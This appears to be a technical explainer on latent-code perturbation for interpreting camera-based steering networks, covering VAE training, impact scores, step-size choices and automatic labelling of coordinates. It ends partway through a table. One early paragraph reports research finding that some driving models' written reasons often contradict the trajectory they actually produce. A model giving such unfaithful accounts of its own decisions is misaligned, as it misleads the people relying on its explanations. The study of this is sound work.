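# Explaining vision-based control models by perturbing latent codes: what the method shows and where it misleads

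## Control from camera images and the idea of changing a latent code

A vision-based control model is a neural network that turns camera images, sometimes together with speed or route data, into a command such as a steering angle or into a planned trajectory. It learns this mapping from examples and contains no written rules, so researchers have built tools to explain its individual decisions. With one of these tools, latent perturbation, an investigator compresses the camera image into a short list of numbers, changes one number, and records how the command changes.

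The running example is a network that steers a car using images from a single front camera. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2016) describes a version close to the simplest possible, with nine layers and about 250,000 parameters. The network receives one image and outputs 1/r, where r is the turning radius in metres. Zero means straight ahead and negative values mean left, so an output of −0.02 is a left bend with a radius of 50 metres. The only training signal was the steering of human drivers, with no labels for features such as road edges or parked cars. The network still steered about 98% of the time on a typical drive in New Jersey, excluding lane changes and turns from one road to another.

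Suppose the network outputs −0.02 and a passenger asks why the car steered left. The passenger may want to know which part of the image mattered, such as the lower right corner. Saliency maps, which are heat maps laid over the image, address this question. But the lower right corner may contain a parked van, the lane marking next to it and the van's shadow, and the passenger may want to know which of these the network responded to. The passenger may also want to know how large the effect was. The van might account for almost all of the −0.02 or only a hundredth of it, and "the van had an effect" would be true either way.

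Some recent driving models write out a reason in text before they produce a trajectory. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, compared the stated direction with the driven one in scenes where the text committed to left or right. The two directions matched in 187 of 202 scenes for AutoVLA on one dataset, but in only 71 of 155 for Alpamayo-1.5, slightly worse than chance. A stated reason is therefore weak evidence of what caused the trajectory, or even of which way the trajectory goes. Changing something and observing the output is slower but more reliable.

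### From image to code to command

The 2016 network has no obvious place to make such a change. Its five convolutional layers were meant to extract image features and its three fully connected layers to act as a controller, but Bojarski and colleagues warn that end-to-end training leaves no clear boundary between the two functions. *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning* (2017) repeats the warning for PilotNet, a steering network with the same nine-layer layout.

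One remedy is to separate image processing from control. An encoder compresses the image into a latent code, a short vector z whose entries are called coordinates. The controller receives only this code and produces the command, while a separate decoder reconstructs a picture from the same code. Khan, Schön and Wenzel (2019) used this design in a driving simulator in *Latent Space Reinforcement Learning for Steering Angle Prediction*. Their encoder reduces a 128 × 128 colour image to 64 numbers, and their decoder turns those numbers into a map that assigns each pixel to one of 13 classes of scene content. They trained the controller separately, by trial and error with rewards for staying in lane.

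The decoder's target affects what the latent code records. Information about the weather helps the decoder rebuild a photograph, but it is of little use for producing a map of scene classes, which looks the same in rain and in sunshine. A code trained to produce that map is therefore less likely to record the weather. Changing the code later cannot restore information that the encoder discarded.

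From here on, the running example follows *Exploring Latent Pathways* (Bairouk, Maras and colleagues, 2024). The encoder receives a colour image of 78 × 200 pixels, which is 46,800 numbers, and reduces it to 32 coordinates. The controller is a neural circuit policy, a sparsely connected recurrent network, here with only 19 neurons. The decoder is not used while the car drives. Compressing the image this much seems to reduce accuracy somewhat. In tenfold cross-validation on recorded drives, the steering error on test data averaged 4.67, against 3.22 for a 19-neuron controller of the same type behind an ordinary convolutional network. Both averages have standard deviations of nearly 4, so the gap is only suggestive.

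### The variational autoencoder

The encoder and decoder of the running case form a variational autoencoder, or VAE, a design that Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, introduced. An ordinary autoencoder assigns each image a single point. A VAE's encoder assigns it a small cloud: for every coordinate it outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, the posterior spread. During training the code is a random draw from that cloud,

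z = μ + σε,

where ε is noise from a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Writing the draw this way keeps the randomness in ε, outside the network, so that training can still adjust μ and σ by following the gradient of the loss. The decoder then has to rebuild the image from a slightly noisy code.

The loss has two parts. The first, reconstruction error, measures how much the rebuilt image differs from the original. In the running example, it is the squared difference summed over the pixels. The second, a Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how much the encoder's distribution over latent codes differs from a fixed reference distribution, called the prior. The prior is usually an independent standard normal distribution for each coordinate of the code.

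In general the KL divergence of a distribution q from a distribution p is the average of ln q(z) − ln p(z) over draws from q. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions coincide. Muñoz and Ramele (2026), in *KL Divergence Between Gaussians*, work through the Gaussian case line by line, and for a single coordinate the argument is short. With q of mean μ and spread σ, and p standard normal,

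ln q(z) − ln p(z) = −ln σ − (z − μ)²/(2σ²) + z²/2.

Over draws from q, the average of (z − μ)² is σ² and the average of z² is μ² + σ². Substituting these gives

KL = ½ (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²),

and the full term is the sum over all 32 coordinates.

The formula penalises a mean that differs from zero and a spread that is above or below 1. The mean adds ½μ², so a coordinate with μ = 2 and σ = 1 has a penalty of 2. The logarithm makes the penalty large for small spreads, about 1.8 when μ = 0 and σ = 0.1. The penalty is zero only when μ = 0 and σ = 1, but a coordinate with those values for every image carries no information about any of them.

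The two parts of the loss conflict. Good reconstruction requires clearly different means for different images and little noise around each mean, and both of these raise the KL term. Training settles on a compromise in which a coordinate departs from the prior only as far as the gain in reconstruction justifies the increase in the KL term. A coordinate that doesn't improve reconstruction stays near the prior and is called inactive. Because of the noise, the decoder receives many slightly different codes for the same image, so it has to produce similar pictures from neighbouring codes. This is why it makes sense to change a code slightly and look at the result. However, the formula does not tie one coordinate to the parked van and another to the lane edge.

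The running case has a third part in its loss, the steering error, and Bairouk and colleagues train everything together on

loss = 0.1 × reconstruction error + 0.001 × KL term + 0.066 × steering error.

It is hard to tell from the weights alone which part dominates, because the first part is a sum over thousands of pixels and the second is a sum over 32 coordinates. Sharp turns count more than straight stretches in the steering error because each frame's weight grows exponentially with the size of the human driver's command. The steering error also shapes the encoder, so the code keeps information that helps with steering as well as information that helps reconstruct the scene. In an earlier paper, *Variational Autoencoder for End-to-End Control of Autonomous Driving*, Amini, Schwarting and colleagues went further by training one of their 25 coordinates to be the steering command itself.

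### Four steps

With these parts in place the method is short:

1. Encode the camera image to get its code z.
2. Change one coordinate by an amount δ and leave the other 31 alone.
3. Run the controller on the original code and on the changed one.
4. Compare the two commands.

If c stands for the controller and eⱼ for a vector with a 1 in position j and zeros elsewhere, the result is the difference

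c(z + δeⱼ) − c(z).

In an invented example, the original code gives the command −0.002, a barely perceptible left bend with a radius of 500 metres. Raising coordinate 7 by one unit changes the command to −0.012, a radius of about 83 metres. The effect of that change for that image is −0.010. This number gives both the direction and the size of the effect, which is the part of the passenger's question that a heat map answers least well. Decoding the changed code also produces an image showing what coordinate 7 alters in the scene, which is a starting point for the question of kind. The automatic perturbation tool that Bairouk and colleagues published in 2024 does this for all 32 coordinates.

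Real controllers are nonlinear, so the effect of a given δ can differ between images. The same change to coordinate 7 may turn the steering wheel on a bend and have no effect on a straight road. Each result therefore applies to one image, one coordinate and one δ until someone averages over many images. If the controller were a weighted sum of its inputs, one measurement per coordinate would be enough, because the effect of a given δ would be the same for every image.

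Holding everything else fixed takes some care. Both runs must start from the same z, because drawing a fresh random code for the second run would change all 32 coordinates at once. The 19-neuron controller is recurrent, so the state it carries over from earlier frames must also be identical in the two runs. The form of the command matters too. The controller that Khan and colleagues trained chooses among only three steering values, −0.4, 0 and 0.4, so a perturbation has no visible effect until it changes the choice, and then the effect is large. Even when the measured effect is zero, the perturbation may have nearly changed the choice.

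### Where the code sits

So far the code has been an intermediate step between the image and the command. In this first arrangement, (a), the investigator feeds the changed code directly into the controller and doesn't need a changed image. This only works on a model that has such a code, and most control models were built without one.

In the second arrangement, (b), the code belongs to a separate image generator. The investigator changes the generator's code, lets it draw a new picture, and feeds the picture to a control model that no one has altered. With G for the generator, w for its code and f for the whole control model, the result is

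f(G(w + δeⱼ)) − f(G(w)).

The second term is the response to the picture generated from the unchanged code, not to the camera image. A generator working from a short code never reproduces a photograph exactly, so using the camera image as the baseline would count the generator's blurring as part of the effect. Arrangement (b) would work on the 2016 network without modifying it.

Researchers have applied (b) and closely related methods to driving and games. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Driving* (2021) describes STEEX, which uses a pre-trained generator to restyle a driving scene while keeping its layout, and OCTET, which can also move the objects in the scene. *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021) presents a method for agents that play Atari games. It moves through a network's latent space to create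 altered game screens, which are meant to explain why the agent did not choose another action. Manalu and colleagues also feed altered images to unaltered driving models, but they erase objects with an inpainting tool rather than using a latent code.

The arrangements support different claims. Arrangement (a) can show a causal effect inside the network, such as how much further left the controller steers when the investigator raises one coordinate and changes nothing else. This causal claim is unusually secure because the investigator sets the coordinate directly and can repeat the run exactly. But it doesn't establish that any photograph would produce the changed code, or that coordinate 7 should be called "parked van". Arrangement (b) can show that the control model outputs a different command when one image replaces another. This tests the whole path from pixels to steering, but the response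 is to everything the generator altered, including changes the investigator did not intend and may not notice.

The one direct comparison in a recent driving model suggests that how a feature responds to an image edit is a poor guide to how changing that feature affects the driving. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues, 2026) studied a planner that uses a front camera, the car's recent motion and the intended route. The researchers had an image-editing model turn green lights red or add stop signs and pedestrians, and recorded which of the planner's internal features rose or fell. Separately, they amplified the same features by hand and measured the change in braking. The two measurements had the same sign in 61% of cases, where chance would give about half. Their correlation was 0.172, so one accounts for roughly 3% of the variation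 in the other. The editor was not a latent-code generator, and some of its edits may have been poor. A mismatch would also be expected because an edited picture changes many features together, while the hand intervention changes only one.

Neither claim is yet a claim about the world, such as "had the van not been there, the car would have driven straight". The changed picture may show a scene that cannot occur. For example, *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reproduces a generated screen meant to show when an agent playing Ms. Pac-Man would move left instead of right, but Ms. Pac-Man is missing from the screen.

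A dependence inside the network can be real and still be on the wrong thing. *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) recounts earlier work showing that models trained to imitate human drivers can pick up cues that merely accompany the right action. If vans in the training data mostly stood on bends, a steering network might turn left when a van appears on a straight road. Perturbing the code could measure this dependence accurately, but identifying it as a mistake requires some knowledge of roads. For that reason, the 2026 paper bases its test of what is causal on physics and geometry rather than on the statistics of the driving data.

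All the measurements above are open loop, meaning that the investigator compares outputs on recorded images and those outputs don't affect the car's path. On the road the loop is closed, so a command that is slightly too far left changes the next image, which changes the next command. Bojarski and colleagues accounted for this in training by adding images shifted and rotated away from the lane centre, each with a steering value that would bring the car back within two seconds, because a network trained only on good driving slowly drifts off the road. If a perturbation changes one command by −0.010, the single-frame difference is the same whether the effect fades within a few frames as the car corrects its course or grows.

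## The size of the change and the score of its effect

The difference c(z + δeⱼ) − c(z) depends on the choice of δ, and a code with 32 coordinates gives 32 such differences per image. To rank the coordinates by their effect on steering, a researcher has to choose how far to move each one and how to reduce the resulting commands to a single number. The Automatic Latent Perturbation tool, which Bairouk and colleagues published in 2024 with the model of the running example, was an early attempt to do both without a person looking at every picture. A different step size can reverse the ranking of two coordinates.

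### How the 2024 tool computes a score

The controller came from *Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy* (Lechner, Hasani and colleagues, 2020). It connected 32 image features, supplied by an ordinary convolutional network, to a steering output through 19 neurons and 253 synapses. Bairouk and colleagues replaced the convolutional network with a VAE. They trained on 16-frame sequences from the earlier team's five hours of camera recordings, along with the driver's steering commands.

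Before this method, researchers usually studied a latent code by changing one coordinate, decoding the result and looking at the picture. Bairouk and colleagues object that this takes too long with many coordinates and doesn't readily expose the ones that carry no information. Their tool automates the inspection by decoding the changed codes and attaching class labels to the parts of the picture that changed. It also sends the changed codes to the controller.

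For a given image and coordinate j, the steering half computes three commands. The unchanged code gives y⁰, raising the coordinate by two posterior spreads gives y⁺, and lowering it by the same amount gives y⁻. The encoder outputs a new posterior spread for every image, so the length of the step varies between coordinates and also between images. The impact score is the mean of three absolute differences:

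Iⱼ = (|y⁺ − y⁰| + |y⁻ − y⁰| + |y⁺ − y⁻|) / 3.

With commands of 1, 3 and 0, for example, the differences are 2, 1 and 3, and the score is 2. The formula is simpler than it looks. When three numbers lie on a line, the two shorter gaps always add up to the longest one, so the sum of all three is twice the distance between the largest and the smallest number. That gives

Iⱼ = ⅔ × (largest command − smallest command).

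The score is a rescaled range of the three commands, so the value of the middle one doesn't affect it. A score of 2.5 means the commands spanned 3.75 units.

### High scores on badly predicted images

Bairouk and colleagues compared the images with the largest and smallest steering errors. Impact scores ranged from 0.1 to 2.5 on the worst-predicted tenth and lay between 0 and 0.5 on the best-predicted tenth. Coordinate 2 stood out because its scores varied widely among the badly predicted images and much less among the others. The researchers suggest that such a coordinate may reflect critical features of the scene, such as unexpected conditions or moving obstacles, and that the low scores on well-predicted images come from calmer driving.

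That could be right, but ordinary bends could produce the same pattern. Suppose a network always steers 20% less than the human driver, and moving some coordinate up or down always changes its command by 10%. On a bend where the driver's command is 10, the network outputs 8. The squared error is 4, the three commands span 1.6, and the score is 1.07. On a nearly straight stretch where the driver's command is 1, the squared error is 0.04 and the score is 0.11. Both the error and the score are much higher on the bend, even though there is no obstacle and the coordinate represents the same thing in both places.

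Some details of the model make this explanation plausible. Bairouk and colleagues cite an analysis of the original controller in which individual neurons specialised in driving straight or in turning, so the controller's sensitivity to a coordinate may well differ between the two. Training also gives extra weight to large commands. This should reduce errors on sharp turns, which makes the explanation less plausible for bends, but it also favours a controller that reacts strongly when the code indicates a turn.

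There are at least two other possible explanations. If the encoder is less certain about an unfamiliar image, its posterior spreads grow, the tool takes larger steps, and the scores rise even though the controller is no more sensitive than before. Alternatively, the sensitivity itself may cause the errors. If the command changes by 4 units for each unit of change in a coordinate, an encoding mistake of 0.1 in that coordinate shifts the command by 0.4. The same mistake has almost no effect in a coordinate that the controller hardly uses.

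*Optical Flow Matters* (Makiyeh, Bastourous and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up paper from an overlapping team, retrained the VAE model and the convolutional version and listed the error for each of the ten test portions of the data. One portion had an error of 23.98 with the VAE model, 42% of the total over all ten. That portion was also the worst for the convolutional version, at 17.12. Since two different ways of processing the image do worst on the same portion, the difficulty probably lies mostly in the recordings. The cause could be bends, but it could also be poor light or heavy traffic.

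The separate figures also suggest that the VAE reduces accuracy. The earlier averages of 4.67 and 3.22 left this uncertain because their standard deviations were large, but those deviations mostly reflect differences between the portions. In the retrained models the averages were 5.68 and 3.68, and the VAE model did worse on all ten portions.

An investigator could easily check whether bends explain the difference in scores by grouping images by the driver's command and comparing high-error with low-error images within each group. If the difference persisted, bends could not be the whole explanation. Bairouk and colleagues report no such comparison, so their evidence supports an association between error and score but doesn't establish its cause. The cause matters because they propose using the score to select difficult images for labelling and retraining. If bends account for the difference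 in scores, sorting the images by the driver's command would select much the same ones without a perturbation.

### Sign, shape and error

Suppose the command responds to a coordinate along a straight line with slope b, meaning that a change of δ in the coordinate adds bδ to the command. A step of size h in each direction then spreads the three commands over 2h|b|, and the score is

Iⱼ = 4h|b| / 3.

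The score depends on the step h as well as the slope b, so doubling h doubles the score. It ignores the sign of b, so a coordinate that steers the car left when it increases can have the same score as one that steers it right, even though direction is the first thing a passenger needs to know when asking why the car went left.

The score also depends on the shape of the response. Suppose raising the coordinate and lowering it both add the same amount d to the command. The commands then span d rather than 2d, and the score is 2d/3, half of what a straight-line response with changes of +d and −d would give. A one-sided response, where raising the coordinate adds d and lowering it does nothing, also gives 2d/3, so the score alone can't distinguish these cases. A coordinate that tracks the distance to a parked van might produce a one-sided response, because the controller should steer away from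 a closer van but may not need to react to a more distant one.

The three commands contain the missing information, and it takes only two subtractions to recover it:

- (y⁺ − y⁻)/2 gives the signed effect. It is bh for the straight line, 0 for the equal change on both sides, and d/2 for the one-sided response.
- (y⁺ + y⁻)/2 − y⁰ gives the shift common to both directions. It is 0, d and d/2 in the same three cases.

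Signed effects can cancel when averaged over many images, for example if changing a coordinate shifts the steering left on half of them and right on the other half. The average absolute effect is therefore worth reporting alongside the signed average.

A large score also doesn't mean that the perturbation made the driving worse. The score compares commands with each other, while the steering error compares a command with the driver's. If the network's command is off by e and a perturbation adds d, the squared error changes by

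(e + d)² − e² = 2ed + d².

How much a perturbation changes the squared error depends heavily on how wrong the network already was. If the original error e is 2 and the perturbation changes the command by d = 0.5, the squared error rises by 2.25. If d = −0.5, it falls by 1.75. If the original command was exactly right, a change of 0.5 in either direction adds only 0.25. This affects another plot by Bairouk and colleagues, which shows the squared error after perturbing each coordinate on 1,000 images. They interpret the plot as showing where the predictions are most uncertain.

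The same difficulty affects Makiyeh and colleagues' comparison of two models. When they added optical flow, an estimate of how each pixel moves between consecutive frames, to the camera image, the error of the VAE model fell from 5.68 to 1.82. Under perturbation, the squared error of the new model varied less from coordinate to coordinate, which they take as a sign of robustness. But some of this reduction in variation would follow from the smaller error alone, because a smaller e shrinks the term 2ed.

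The new model's impact scores on its worst-predicted tenth were consistently higher than the camera-only model's. The paper also treats this as an advantage, because a more sensitive model may be better at noticing unfamiliar situations. Bairouk and colleagues, however, had associated small variations in the score with robustness. If low and high scores can both be read as strengths, the score can't be used to choose between two models until someone checks it against an outcome, such as whether it is higher on roads missing from the training data. Neither paper reports such a check. The comparison also used only one of the ten test portions, the one on which the camera-only model had its second-lowest error.

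### How far to move a coordinate

Makiyeh and colleagues used the same formula for the score but moved every coordinate by 0.3 instead of two posterior spreads. They still wrote the step as σ, so the scores in the two papers look more comparable than they are.

An invented pair of coordinates shows how much the step matters. Let the command be the angle of the front wheels in degrees, and let both responses be straight lines. Coordinate A has a posterior spread of 0.05, so the encoder pins down its value precisely for each image. Its population spread, the standard deviation of its mean value across images, is 1. The slope is 4 degrees per unit. Coordinate B has a posterior spread of 0.9, a population spread of 0.44 and a slope of 0.3. The formula 4h|b|/3 gives these scores:

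| Step in each direction | A moves by | B moves by | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two posterior spreads | 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| Fixed step of 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.6 | 0.12 |
| One population spread | 1 | 0.44 | 5.3 | 0.18 |

For the same controller, B appears to matter somewhat more than A with posterior steps. But A appears to matter 13 times as much as B with a fixed step, and 30 times as much with population steps.

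B comes out ahead in the top row because its step is so long. Moving B by 1.8 takes it about four population spreads from its starting value, much further than it usually varies between images, while A moves by only a tenth of its population spread. This mismatch is typical of VAEs, and a short argument shows why. Multiply a coordinate by some factor k, and let the first layers of the decoder and the controller divide by k. The pictures and the commands stay the same, so training can pick whatever k makes the KL term smallest. If S is the average of μ² + σ² over the images, the part of the KL term that depends on k is

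½ (k²S − ln k²),

which is smallest when k²S = 1. So in a fully trained VAE the average of μ² + σ² is about 1 for every coordinate. If the means average zero, the squared population spread and the squared posterior spread add up to 1. A and B both satisfy this to within rounding (1 + 0.0025 and 0.19 + 0.81). A coordinate with a wide posterior spread must then have a narrow population spread, and posterior steps are longest for the coordinates that vary least from image to image.

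Posterior steps have a rationale, but it concerns their effect on the picture. Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, analysed how a VAE should distribute precision among its coordinates. Noise in a coordinate that strongly affects the picture adds more reconstruction error, so the encoder gives that coordinate a smaller posterior spread. At the optimum of their simplified problem, posterior spread multiplied by the decoder's sensitivity is the same for every coordinate that carries information. In one of their examples, a linear decoder turns two coordinates into three outputs. The first coordinate has weights 4, −3 and 5, whose squares sum to 50, and the second has weights 1, 1 and −1, whose squares sum to 3. At the optimum, the first coordinate's squared posterior spread is 3/50 of the second's, so the second's spread is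 about four times as wide.

A step of two posterior spreads should therefore change the decoded picture by roughly the same amount whichever coordinate moves. That's sensible for the half of the tool that labels pictures, but in the steering half it makes the score a ratio of the change in steering to the change in the picture. A coordinate that strongly affects both, like A, gets a short step and a modest score.

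The analysis by Rolínek and colleagues covers VAEs trained only on reconstruction and the KL term. Adding a steering error to the loss, as in the running example, probably makes the steps even less suitable for ranking coordinates by their effect on steering. Noise in a coordinate with a steep slope then also increases the steering error, so training tends to shrink that coordinate's posterior spread further, and the tool takes its shortest steps where the controller is most sensitive.

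Posterior steps measure the effect of the encoder's own uncertainty well. If B could be anywhere from 0.2 to 1.1 for a certain image, it is useful to know how far the steering would move between those values. The passenger, however, wants to know whether the differences between streets that this coordinate tracks have much influence on the steering. Population steps fit that question better, although a full population spread may also produce a code that no real image would. The fixed step of 0.3 lies in between. It is about a third of the population spread for A, but would be three times the spread for a coordinate with a population spread of 0.1.

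Readers can't tell from published scores which coordinates matter unless the spreads are also reported. In the results of Bairouk and colleagues, coordinate 2 may stand out because the controller relies on it, as with A, or because its posterior spread is wide on difficult images, as with B. If the response were a straight line, a reader would need only the slope and the two spreads to convert a score from any row of the table to any other.

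The effect of a change isn't always proportional to its size. Mammen, Kayatas and Wagner (2026), in *Evaluating Physical Consistency and Plausibility in Generative Scenario Models for Autonomous Driving*, tested this on a VAE that generates highway manoeuvres from a code of ten coordinates. Their model has no camera or controller, so the results apply to vision-based control models only by analogy. They moved each coordinate from its average value by up to three population spreads in both directions, and separately by fixed amounts between 0.1 and 0.5. Four coordinates had a clear effect with a fairly consistent direction, such as speed rising with the coordinate, but the size of the effect was not proportional to the step. Even fourth-degree polynomials fitted to all types of manoeuvre together left between 23% and 66% of the variation unexplained. Within one type, polynomials of degree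 one to three were enough, with the degree depending on the type.

If steering controllers behave similarly, a ranking made with one step size may not hold for another, even after correcting for the spreads. Trying several step sizes and scoring bends and straight roads separately would be safer. Mammen and colleagues also divide each effect by the normal variation of the quantity it changes. A steering study could divide by the standard deviation of the steering commands over a drive, so that a score of 0.1 would mean the same thing for any vehicle.

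### Coordinates that carry almost no information

B has a large posterior spread and a small population spread, so it is close to being an inactive coordinate, one that stays near the prior for every image. VAEs commonly have some of these. *Tackling Over-pruning in Variational Autoencoders* (2017) describes a VAE trained on images of handwritten digits in which only 30 of 50 coordinates stayed active, and reports that inactive coordinates almost never recover. Bairouk and colleagues do not report how many of their 32 coordinates are active.

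In an invented example, an inactive coordinate has a posterior spread of 0.995, a population spread of 0.1 and a slope of 0.1 degrees per unit. Moving it by two posterior spreads, or 1.99, in each direction gives a score of 0.27, which is unremarkable among the scores of 0 to 0.5 that Bairouk and colleagues report for well-predicted images. Moving it by one population spread gives a score of 0.013. The smaller score is closer to the coordinate's effect on the road if the controller receives the encoder's mean values, because the coordinate then hardly changes from one image to the next.

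Training creates little pressure to remove this leftover slope. While the model trains, the inactive coordinate feeds the controller random noise with a standard deviation of about 1, and a slope of 0.1 turns that into an extra squared error of about 0.01, which is tiny compared with errors of several units. Rolínek and colleagues call an inactive coordinate "passive", and their definition requires that the decoder's output not depend on it. The definition doesn't require the same of a separately attached controller.

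Researchers use different thresholds for calling a coordinate active. Burda, Grosse and Salakhutdinov (2015), in *Importance Weighted Autoencoders*, call a coordinate active if the variance of its mean value across the data exceeds 0.01, which corresponds to a population spread of 0.1. *Tackling Over-pruning in Variational Autoencoders* uses a threshold of 0.02 for the same variance, or a spread of about 0.14. Rolínek and colleagues select coordinates with a population spread above 0.5. B has a spread of 0.44, so it is active by the first two standards and inactive by the third. A claim that a model has "12 active coordinates" therefore means little without the threshold.

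Clapham, Bonheme and Grzes (2026), in *Entropy-Based Characterisation of the Polarised Regime in Latent Variable Models*, describe a third type, the mixed coordinate, which is active for some images and inactive for others. A coordinate that records a van's position could be mixed if it carries information only when a van is in view. Posterior steps give odd scores for such a coordinate. Suppose the posterior spread is 0.05 with a van present and 1 without, and the slope is 0.3 in both cases. The score is then 0.04 for images with a van and 0.8 for images without one, so the coordinate seems to matter twenty times more when the van is absent, unless the controller has learned to ignore the coordinate in those images.

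Clapham and colleagues trained simple classifiers on latent codes and found that including the inactive coordinates gave small but consistent improvements once all coordinates were on a common scale. Inactive coordinates may therefore carry some information in very small values, which a controller could use if its slope were steep enough. With a population spread of 0.1 and a slope of 10, a coordinate scores 1.3 under population steps, seven times as much as B. The gains were slight and came from classification tasks, so they don't show that inactive coordinates often matter, but they are a reason to compute a coordinate's score before deleting it. Scores for single coordinates also miss any effect that appears only when two coordinates move together.

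### One frame or many

All the calculations so far treat the command as a response to a single code. A recurrent controller's command also depends on earlier codes, so an investigator has to decide how long the perturbation lasts. The published formulas for the impact score have no time index, so they could describe a change to one frame or to all 16 frames of a sequence, and the two can give very different results.

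Suppose, for example, that a controller sets each frame's command to 90% of the previous command plus 10% of a value computed from the current code, and that a perturbation raises this value by 1 degree. If the perturbation lasts for one frame, it raises the command by 0.1 degrees in that frame. Because each command depends on the previous one, the next two are still 0.09 and 0.081 degrees too high, even though the code has returned to normal. If the perturbation stays in place, its effect grows to 0.81 degrees after 16 frames and approaches 1 degree. A score computed from the first frame alone would be a tenth of the eventual effect.

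A controller that responds to the difference between the current code and the previous one would do the opposite, reacting fully in the first frame of a lasting change and then not at all. The 19-neuron controller is more complicated than either of these, so finding out how it responds requires running it on a whole sequence with the perturbation in place.

The right duration depends on what the perturbation represents. A parked van stays in view for a second or more, so changing its coordinate for a single frame does not match anything that happens on a street. A flash of sunlight or a corrupted camera image, however, can last for only one frame.

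The duration also matters once the command reaches the wheels. Take a car with 2.7 metres between its axles, driving at 15 metres per second, and suppose that a perturbation turns the front wheels by 0.5 degrees. The resulting curvature is the tangent of that angle divided by the distance between the axles,

κ = tan(0.5°) / 2.7 ≈ 0.00323 per metre,

which is a bend with a radius of about 310 metres. If the wheels keep this angle for 2 seconds, the car covers 30 metres and drifts sideways by

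½ κ × 30² ≈ 1.45 metres.

A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 0.85 metres of room on each side, so it would be well over the line.

If the same change lasts for only one frame of a camera that records 30 per second, the car travels 0.5 metres with its wheels turned, which changes its heading by 0.5κ, or about 0.0016 radians. It then drives straight in the slightly wrong direction and drifts sideways by about 0.0016 × 30, or 5 centimetres, over the same 30 metres. Two steering errors of 0.5 degrees in the measured frame have the same impact score, but the drifts they cause can differ by a factor of 30, depending on how long the errors last.

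Both figures assume that nothing corrects the steering. In closed loop, a working controller would steer back, so the drift from a lasting perturbation could be much smaller than 1.45 metres. Only a test on the road or in a simulator can show how much smaller.

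## Giving a coordinate a meaning

Telling a passenger that the car steered left "because coordinate 7 went up" explains little unless someone knows what coordinate 7 tracks in the scene, such as the distance to a parked van. VAE training doesn't label the coordinates, so investigators have to work out their meanings afterwards. They usually do this with a sweep, in which they decode copies of one code that differ only in the value of a single coordinate, then compare the images.

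### Naming by eye

Amini and colleagues did this in 2018 for their 25-coordinate driving VAE. They published the rows for six of the coordinates, each with a short description, and reported that the network had learned to represent lane markings, surrounding vehicles and the weather without any labels for them.

One of the six was trained to be the steering command, so the researchers did not have to guess its name. For each frame, they divided the car's yaw rate (how fast it turns about its vertical axis) by its speed to get the curvature of its path. The loss included the squared difference between the coordinate and that curvature. The decoder received this coordinate along with the other 24.

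In Amini and colleagues' network, the encoder computes all 25 coordinates side by side from the same preceding layer. One of them is the steering command, and no separate controller reads the other 24. If an investigator changes the weather coordinate, the decoded picture may change from snow to dry road, but the command stays the same. Amini and colleagues' conclusion that such rows of pictures explain how the network arrives at its steering therefore doesn't follow. In the running example, by contrast, the controller reads the whole code, so changing a weather coordinate can change the steering.

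The published rows also leave out 19 coordinates, and readers can't tell whether those had clear meanings. Showing only a few good rows hides any coordinates that have no meaningful effect, change several factors or show the same factor as another coordinate. *Towards Evaluating Robustness of Prompt Adherence in Text to Image Models* (2025) examined every coordinate of its VAEs and found all three kinds, along with some that changed only one factor.

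Changing a single coordinate sometimes has almost no visible effect. *On the Road to Clarity* (Roshdi, Petzold and colleagues, 2024) studied a VAE with 50 coordinates, trained on simulated street scenes from a pedestrian's viewpoint, and found that moving one or a few coordinates barely changed the picture. The researchers tried several groupings and kept the one that was easiest to interpret, five groups of ten. Raising one group seemed to add a car, and raising another seemed to add a pedestrian. Each of these names describes the effect of moving ten coordinates together in equal steps. Choosing the grouping that was easiest to interpret also made it more likely that a name would seem to fit by luck.

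A language model can replace the human viewer. *LatentExplainer* (Zhu, Choi and colleagues, 2024) shows a sweep to a model that accepts images and prompts it to describe the pattern of change in a sentence. The method repeats the question and keeps the answer most similar to the others. If the answers disagree too much, the output is "No clear explanation", a sensible safeguard against naming a coordinate that does nothing. But agreement shows only that one model is consistent, and it could make the same mistake each time. One of the prompts also states that two rows of pictures show the same pattern of change, which a test of the name should establish.

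### How the 2024 tool labels a coordinate

The image half of the tool that Bairouk and colleagues built needs no viewer at all. For one image and one coordinate, it works as follows:

1. Decode the code with the coordinate raised by two posterior spreads, and again with it lowered by the same amount.
2. Subtract the second picture from the first and divide by the largest difference.
3. Keep the pixels whose difference is above the 90th percentile.
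4. Group the kept pixels that touch each other into regions.
5. Use DeepLabV3+, a segmentation network that assigns every pixel a class such as road or car, to find the most common class in each region.
6. Count the regions won by each class.

The threshold in step 3 is relative, so the tool keeps about 1,560 of the image's 15,600 pixels (78 × 200) however small the differences are. An inactive coordinate may change the picture too little for anyone to see, but it still gets about 1,560 marked pixels and a label. Step 2 has already removed the size of the change, because its division makes the largest difference 1 for every coordinate. The tool was meant to expose inactive coordinates, but to do so it would need a minimum difference in absolute terms.

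The subtraction keeps the sign, so step 3 favors pixels that brighten over pixels that darken when the coordinate rises. Suppose raising a coordinate darkens the road and leaves the sky unchanged. The differences are negative on the road and close to zero in the sky, so the top tenth lies in the sky, and the tool labels the coordinate "sky", which the coordinate doesn't affect. The sign of a coordinate is also arbitrary, since a VAE that had learned it in reverse could produce the same pictures, commands and loss. Raising the coordinate would then brighten the road, and the label would change to "road". Using the absolute difference would solve this.

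Counting is also a problem, partly because the paper describes it in two ways. The text says that the classes with the most marked pixels win, whereas the algorithm gives every region one vote regardless of its size. In this invented example, the two rules lead to different names, and a third rule leads to another:

| Class | Share of the whole picture | Marked pixels | Regions won | Share of marked pixels ÷ share of picture |
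|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 40% | 700 | 2 | 1.1 |
| Trees | 30% | 260 | 14 | 0.6 |
| Vehicles | 5% | 600 | 1 | 7.7 |
| Sky | 25% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

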